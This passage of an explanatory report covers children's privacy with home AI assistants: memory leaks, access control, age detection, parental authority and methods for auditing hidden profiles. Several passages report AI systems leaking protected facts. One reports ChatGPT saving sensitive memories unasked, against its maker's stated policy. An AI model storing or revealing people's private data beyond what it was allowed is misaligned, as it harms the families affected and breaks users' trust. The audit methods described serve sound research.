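Longer use tends to make leaks more common. The CIMemories test gives a model more than 100 facts about an invented person and a series of tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69% for the leading models. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model had leaked about 26% of the protected facts at least once after 48 tasks, while special training kept the figure below 5%. However, *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that later training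 for harmless purposes can undo a model's ability to judge what to withhold, so a software update could unintentionally weaken a limit. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) also found that agents with memory broke rules more often than agents without it, and increasingly so over time.

An assistant can reveal private information without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) showed that an observer can sometimes work out that a model had a particular memory from a reply that never mentions it. If Ella's mother asks for dinner ideas and every suggestion suits a reluctant eater, she may guess why. A father who hears "I can't discuss that" can also infer that there is something to discuss, so the assistant should answer in the same way whether or not it has anything to hide.

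It is safer to have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide who can read a stored note. Each note would carry a list of the people allowed to read it, and the software would check who is asking before sending the model anything. The title of *Authorization Before Context* (2026) describes this order. The model can't reveal a note it never received, but the check works only if the lists are correct. When *GateMem* added information about the requester and the access rules to a system that searches past conversations, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to withhold information in households fell only from 19.0% to 14.7%, and its rate of proper answers fell from 51.1% to 39.1%.

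Filters that check a model's output also remove some useful information. In the workplace tests by Gupta and colleagues, two such filters reduced violations to about 6%, but the better one kept only 77.9% of the information that the task required. An office would find it hard to work with that loss. It is easier to accept at home, where a parent who gets no answer from the speaker can usually ask the child.

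### Recognising a child in order to protect her

*GateMem* told each model who was asking. A kitchen speaker has to work that out, which is awkward because it may have to analyse a child's voice or face before it can give her special protection.

Estimating age from a voice is the less intrusive method, since the device only has to classify the person as a child or an adult and can then discard the sound. It still has to analyse everyone who speaks, including visitors. If the software mistakes a child for an adult in 5% of her requests and she makes 20 a day, it treats one request a day, on average, as an adult's. That hardly matters if the device doesn't store requests, but one with a permanent memory would accumulate about 365 of these errors a year.

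ChatGPT's age prediction, which uses account details and behaviour instead of voices, shows how such a system can fail. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would apply teenage settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age. But according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, test accounts registered to adults did not switch to those settings over many days of testing, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A smart speaker registered to a parent could easily have the same weakness, because most of the account's details belong to an adult.

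Voiceprints could distinguish 13-year-old Ella from her younger brother, which the age-graded rule requires, and let her open her own notes. *Your Home Remembers* recommends speaker verification to stop one resident from reading another's information. But the company or the device must then store a template of each child's voice and update it as the child grows. Voice recognition is also least reliable for the youngest children, and a visiting child has no stored voiceprint.

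The third option is to treat the whole home as if a child were always present. The speaker would answer questions but keep no personal memory unless an adult unlocked that feature with a phone or a code. This is probably the best default for shared rooms, because it protects Sam on his first visit without the device having to detect him. Adults lose some convenience, especially a grandmother without a smartphone. This option also can't give a six-year-old and a 15-year-old different degrees of privacy, but that matters little if the speaker stores nothing. Ella can ask private questions through her own account, where age-based privacy rules can apply.

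### The case for parents' authority

Parents can reasonably object to all of this. They are responsible for the child and know her far better than a designer does. If Ella comes to harm after confiding in the speaker, her parents will live with the consequences. American law generally presumes that fit parents act in their children's best interests, as the Supreme Court held in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979) and *Troxel v. Granville* (2000). Those decisions restrain governments, so a company is free to sell an assistant that keeps a teenager's questions private. A law that forced every company to do so could face a constitutional challenge.

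*Gillick* held that parents have authority for the child's benefit, and that this authority shrinks as the child becomes able to decide for herself. Most parents already act on this when they stop reading a daughter's diary or wait outside while she talks to a doctor. Privacy by default would apply the same principle to the assistant. Parents could still ask her questions, set rules, or refuse to have the device in the house.

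The safety argument for letting parents read everything is harder to answer. About a third of the parents in the MMGuardian study first learned of a possible suicide risk from an alert. The age-graded rule keeps such alerts, but a parent who read everything would notice some dangers the assistant missed. Children, though, would never ask some questions if they knew a parent would read them. Nobody has measured how many dangers parents would catch or how many questions children would hold back. The case for letting parents see more is strong for a young child or one with a known serious risk, and much weaker for a healthy 16-year-old.

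Some parents also resent a company deciding what they may know about their own child. They have a point when the company keeps the record itself, as OpenAI does with a teenager's conversations. The objection is weaker when the record is deleted, because then the company doesn't have the information either.

Strict limits on monitoring might also drive worried parents to hidden spying apps. An assistant could instead let parents openly turn on closer monitoring, which would notify the child and expire after 30 days unless renewed. A family might use it in the weeks after a daughter comes home from hospital following a suicide attempt. No setting can stop a controlling parent from renewing it every month until a child turns 18, but the parent would have to decide again each time, and the child would be told.

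## How can a profile that nobody is shown be detected and audited?

Outside testers can find out which companies a home assistant contacts and, with some effort, whether it remembers a particular fact about a child. They can't see everything the company has stored. Their most useful test is to tell the assistant a detail about a child who doesn't exist, then check whether that detail turns up in answers, advertisements or downloaded data. Confirming that a deleted profile is gone requires access to the company's systems.

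### Why policies and settings pages aren't enough

Privacy policies and settings pages don't list what a company has stored or inferred about a particular child. According to the FTC, Amazon kept some transcripts of children's Alexa recordings after parents had deleted the recordings. The parents couldn't tell this from the app.

Policies can also be vague or missing. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) looked for the privacy policies of 450 Alexa skills (apps). They could obtain only 188, and 129 of those never mentioned Alexa or Amazon. Amazon's own pages didn't clearly disclose that it used people's interactions with its Echo speakers to target advertising until after the researchers published their evidence.

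In January 2026, De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha published *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, an audit of the privacy settings and policies of a Google Home Mini, an Amazon Echo Dot and Siri on a laptop, all set up with new accounts. Three evaluators gave each device 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven measures of how usable its privacy settings were, and on its compliance with each of ten principles of PIPEDA, Canada's privacy law for businesses. The combined score is the average of the usability and compliance scores, each as a share of its maximum. Three people aged 18 to 24 also tried four tasks on each device.

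| | Google Home | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability of privacy settings (out of 14) | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Canadian privacy principles (out of 20) | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| Combined score (out of 1) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Average time to turn off voice history | 95 seconds | 103 seconds | 140 seconds |

The testers found that turning off Alexa's voice history could take up to 36 hours to work, and that Siri's voice history control was outside the main Siri menu.

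De Clark and colleagues conclude that usability and legal compliance conflict, but their scores hardly support this. Google Home beat Alexa on both, and the usability scores differ by a single point. All three devices got full marks for how easy the settings were to find, because that measure required only a visible way into the privacy menu, but the young testers still got lost looking for particular controls.

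The more serious limit for detecting a hidden profile is that the evaluators checked whether a company offers deletion, not whether it actually deletes the data. A device could therefore score 20 out of 20 even if its maker kept a hidden profile of every child in the house.

### What traffic and apps reveal

Without the company's help, a tester can put her own router between a speaker and the internet and record where the data goes. Iqbal and colleagues did this with a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Of the 450 skills, 446 made the speaker contact Amazon and 31 made it contact outside companies, some of which specialise in audio advertising and tracking. The speaker encrypted its traffic, so the researchers could see the addresses but not the contents.

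Even when traffic is encrypted, a burst of data during a conversation that nobody addressed to the smart speaker would suggest a false activation. But the router can't show what happens after the data arrives. The traffic leaving the home can look identical whether a company deletes a child's question within a minute or keeps it for ten years.

Testers learn much more when they can read the data an assistant sends. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) examined ten AI assistants that run inside a web browser in *Big Help or Big Brother?*. One, Merlin, collected what people typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax page, and sent users' questions to Google Analytics. Researchers can usually inspect a browser they control, but a speaker with locked software is much harder to inspect.

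The phone app that comes with a toy is easier to examine. As Amir reported in June 2026, Cybernews analysed the Android apps for ten robotic and AI toys. About half of the permissions the apps declared were "dangerous" under Android's classification, meaning they give access to private data or sensitive functions. All ten apps asked for precise location, which the phone needs to find a toy over Bluetooth. Six asked for the microphone and five for the camera.

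Seven of the apps also contained trackers, code from other companies that reports on how people use an app. Most of the trackers handled crash reports and usage statistics, but two apps had advertising and profiling trackers, and the app for the Loona robot had a location tracker.

An app may never use a permission it has or run the tracker code it contains, so researchers have to use the app to find out what it does. In an older study summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, researchers monitored the Android devices of 124 children aged 3 to 5 for an average of nine days and found that 67% of the 451 apps sent identifiers to outside companies. This is better evidence of what apps do than permissions or tracker code, but the researchers had to monitor children to get it.

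Security testing is designed to find out who could break in, not to detect profiles. The firm 7ASecurity tested ten connected toys for the Mozilla Foundation (2025). According to Axios' *Your kid's holiday toy could be a listening device, report says* (2025), the dangers included hackers talking to children through a toy's speaker over insecure Wi-Fi. Such tests can expose a profile by accident, as when Eiliko's maker left its database open and a researcher found the personality traits it had inferred about users, but an audit should also work when the database is secure.

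### Matched personas

Advertising can reveal uses of data that can't be detected at the router. Iqbal and colleagues created nine personas, or invented customers, each with its own Amazon account, Echo speaker and interest, such as fashion, pets or religion. For each persona, they installed 50 popular skills and played spoken commands to the speaker. A tenth account, the control, had a speaker but no skills.

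They then signed a browser in to each account, visited the same websites at the same time, and recorded how much advertisers bid to show an ad. Advertisers tend to pay more to reach people they know something about.

Installing the skills had no clear effect on bids. Once the skills had been spoken to, six of the nine personas attracted significantly higher bids than the control, even after correction for the nine comparisons. The median bid for the pets persona was about five times the control's. Amazon also showed dehumidifier advertisements only to the health persona, which had a skill that reported on air quality.

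All the accounts visited the same sites at the same time, so neither the season nor the choice of website can explain the difference. But each interest had only one account and one speaker, so something odd about a single account could have affected all of its bids, no matter how many the researchers collected.

Personas also can't detect a profile that doesn't influence advertising. If an assistant used its notes about Ella only to answer her mother's questions, advertisers would bid the same amount to show the family ads as before.

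### Comparing a child's data with the company's promises

A tester can also pretend to be several ages and compare the service's behavior with the company's promises. Figueira, Markopoulou and colleagues (2024) did this in *DiffAudit*, testing Duolingo, Minecraft, Quizlet, Roblox, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2023. They created a child, an adolescent and an adult account on each service, and used each service without signing in. They recorded more than 440,000 outgoing requests and used a language model to sort the data in them into categories based on American privacy law.

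None of the six services treated younger users very differently from adults. All of them collected identifiers and personal information before they knew the user's age, and all but YouTube shared such data with outside advertising or tracking companies at that stage. Duolingo promised in its policy that there would be no behavioural tracking by third parties for users under 16, but its child account sent those companies identifiers, location data and information about the user's behaviour.

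These results give a regulator good reason to ask questions, but they don't prove that anyone broke the law. Sending data to an advertising company doesn't show that the company used it for advertising. The language model also made mistakes. On the items it was confident enough to classify, its labels matched those assigned by people about 87% of the time.

YouTube did best, with practices that matched its policies, but Google owns both YouTube and many of the trackers that other services send data to. A company that does its own profiling has less need to send data elsewhere. The makers of the main home assistants are in a similar position, so it would be only mildly reassuring if this method found no problems with their products.

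The researchers also needed decrypted traffic. They had to modify a phone to get it and still couldn't read everything the mobile apps sent. For a speaker or camera, an auditor would probably need a test version from the maker that lets her read its traffic.

### Asking the company for the data

The GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company normally has a month to reply. COPPA's right of review lets American parents do something similar for children under 13. These requests can reveal stored conclusions that never appear on a settings page.

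Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memories in ChatGPT data that 80 adults had requested and then donated. For 96% of the memories, the user's message did not explicitly ask ChatGPT to remember anything. About half of the memories held psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure, and 35% of the participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked it to.

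The 96% figure may be slightly high, because the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and could have missed requests worded differently. Still, the software created most of these users' saved memories without being asked. A parent who wants to know what an assistant has saved about a child should therefore request the data, even if nobody in the family has asked it to remember anything.

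In *Echoes of Privacy* (2024), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues combined data requests with personas. Over 20 months, they played recorded questions and commands to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri, and looked for the labels each company then attached to the account. They found none for Siri.

Alexa attached no interests to the test accounts after general questions, but after commands such as adding a product to a shopping list, it attached the expected interest to every account, in about eight days on average. Google's labels took 18 days on average to appear and were often wrong. Google kept labelling accounts "Not Parents" even after they were used to ask questions meant to suggest a toddler or a teenager in the home.

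The same researchers opened 200 Google accounts and left them unused for a week. Google labelled 195 of them as belonging to homeowners without children, so the label was not evidence of profiling by a speaker. Without the unused accounts for comparison, an auditor who had asked a speaker about mortgages and then found the label "Homeowners" could easily have concluded that the speaker was profiling her.

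A missing label isn't conclusive either. When Iqbal and colleagues asked Amazon for their personas' data a second time after using the skills, the reply left out the health persona's advertising interests, which an earlier reply had included. They asked again, and the interests were still missing.

Visiting children have the most trouble with these requests, because their data is mixed into another family's account. The GDPR lets a company refuse a request if it can show that it can't tell which data belongs to the person, though the child's parents could supply details, such as the date of the visit, to help identify it.

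### Planting a fact about a child who doesn't exist

Vekaria and colleagues provide the closest model for a test of memory. They let browser assistants learn five things about an invented user: location, age, gender, wealth and interests. They then checked whether the assistants had retained these facts and used them to adjust later answers. Four assistants did both for all five facts, even outside the context where they had learned them. Two others, Perplexity and TinaMind, showed no strong sign of doing so.

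A similar test for a home assistant could use an invented seven-year-old called Maya. The auditor sets up 40 test homes and picks 20 at random. In those 20, an adult tells the speaker that Maya loves lighthouses. In the other 20, an adult has the same conversation without mentioning lighthouses. A few weeks later, someone in every home asks what to buy a seven-year-old for her birthday. A person who doesn't know which group each home is in then searches the answers, advertisements and data exports for lighthouses.

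The auditor can also use a different fact for each route into the system. Maya could mention lighthouses to the speaker and hold a drawing of owls up to the camera, while kites appear only in the family calendar. If only kites show up in the system's later output, the calendar is the likely source.

An assistant with memory switched on is supposed to recall what the family told it, so a lighthouse in its answer would prove very little. The test matters where the company has promised to keep nothing, for example because a parent has turned memory off, deleted the conversation or chosen a setting that stores no notes about minors. Auditors can therefore use the test to check several of the design limits proposed for assistants in homes with children.

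### Reading the results

Suppose lighthouses turn up in 12 of the 20 homes with the planted fact and in 3 of the 20 control homes, where they can appear by chance because some children's presents feature them. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such an uneven split if planting the fact made no difference. Lighthouses appeared in 15 homes altogether. The chance that exactly k of those 15 would belong to the planted group is

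P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 15 − k) / C(40, 15),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the results at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, gives p ≈ 0.008. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 125 such audits.

This is strong evidence that the assistant kept the fact, but 40 homes are too few to estimate precisely how often it does so. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15 to 66. The auditor must also report every fact she planted. If she tried ten and published only the one about lighthouses, a standard correction for ten attempts would require p below 0.005, which this result does not meet.

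A rarer fact makes the test more sensitive. If no control home produced a hit, 5 hits in the 20 planted homes would bring p just under the usual limit of 0.05. Detecting small effects requires many more homes. The auditor would need about 120 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30%.

Now suppose the auditor makes 300 independent probes and none of them turns up a planted fact. If the true rate per probe were r, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − r)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

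r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1% per probe. For a family that asks ten such questions a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean about 36 leaks a year.

This calculation assumes that the probes are independent. If the 300 probes were 15 questions in each of 20 homes, and an assistant either keeps a fact or doesn't, the auditor has only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit is about 14% of homes.

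A clean result also can't prove that no profile exists. The company may store the fact and never mention it, or use it only for something the auditor didn't test, such as a risk score. The fact may surface only after the auditor has stopped looking. In 2023, Google's labels for four personas took about five days to change, but a year later they took about 16, so an audit that waited a week would have found most of the changes in 2023 and missed them a year later. The company could also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars changed how they ran when they detected an emissions test.

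### Looking inside the company

An auditor with access to the company's systems can look for the data directly. She needs a list of every place that could hold data about a child, including recordings, transcripts, camera descriptions, memory notes, search indexes, system logs, backups and training datasets. Companies often copy data for convenience, so making this list may be the hardest part.

To test deletion, the auditor could plant the detail about Maya's lighthouses, delete it with the app's ordinary delete button, and search every store on the list. She should search again after the company's stated deadline has passed, and once more after the company has replaced its old backups. A search for Maya's name won't find a voiceprint, so the auditor can compute a new voiceprint from the same test recording and look for a close match.

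Companies usually delete old data with retention jobs, which are scheduled programs that remove records past their time limit. A job can be logged as successful every night and still miss a database that an engineer added last year. A better check is to count the records older than the limit. COPPA requires a published deletion timeframe for children's data, so for a covered service the count should be zero. The auditor can get this count without reading any child's conversations.

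An auditor can use access logs to see which employees opened a recording, but only if the company kept the logs, and Ring had not. Models are harder to audit because she can't search one for a child's words as she could a database. She can, however, check whether deleted recordings stayed in the training data, for example whether those a parent deleted in March were still there in June.

Companies rarely invite such an inspection, but regulators can require one. In Britain, the ICO can order an audit. In the United States, FTC settlements often require an outside assessor to examine a company every two years, commonly for 20 years.

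These assessments can miss a great deal. One assessor found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The company under investigation usually hires and pays the assessor, who may rely heavily on what managers say about their own controls.

COPPA also has private, FTC-approved safe harbor programs. A company that joins one and follows its guidelines counts as complying with most of the COPPA rule. The program must review each member's practices at least once a year, and the 2025 amendments require it to publish a list of its members and report more to the FTC. Parents can therefore check whether a toy is in a program, but they generally can't see what the review found. Programs also depend on income from the companies they review. In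 2021, the FTC removed the program Aristotle from its approved list after FTC staff raised concerns about how well it monitored members.

### A minimum audit

No law described earlier requires a full audit of this kind for home assistants. A reasonable minimum would combine planted facts with an inspection inside the company, because planted facts test the product that families actually use and an inspection can find data that the product never reveals.

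| Part of the audit | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Scope | Speakers, cameras, apps, memory, inferred data, voiceprints, face templates and copies held by other companies; children with accounts, children without them and visitors |
| Access | Devices bought anonymously in shops, plus read-only access to the company's data stores, deletion records and lists of training data |
| Test homes | At least 20 with planted facts and 20 controls, checked for at least six weeks |
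| Frequency | Once a year, and again after any major change to memory, recognition or retention |
| Publication | The full method, every fact planted, all results including failures, and the company's reply |
| Children | No recordings of real children made for the audit |

A test home needs only a new account, a freshly reset device and a separate internet connection in a quiet room, so a regulator or a large consumer group could afford 40 of them. A six-week test allows for the slowest labels that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues saw, which took a little under four weeks to appear. The auditor should publish the plan before starting, so that nobody can drop an unfavorable result unnoticed. Details of a security hole may need to be withheld until the company has fixed it.

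Adults can do most of the auditing that would otherwise involve children. The testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* used accounts set to children's ages. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues recorded one researcher's voice and replayed it so that every account received the same questions.

However, an auditor can't use an adult's voice to test how an assistant treats a speaker it classifies as a child. She could instead play computer-generated children's voices, or existing research recordings whose consent terms allow this use. To test a camera, she could use generated video or footage of child actors. The device may mistake a synthetic child for an adult or a television, so she should first check that it gives the response it would give a child, such as turning on its filter for children's answers. Otherwise, a test that finds no problem might apply only to adults.
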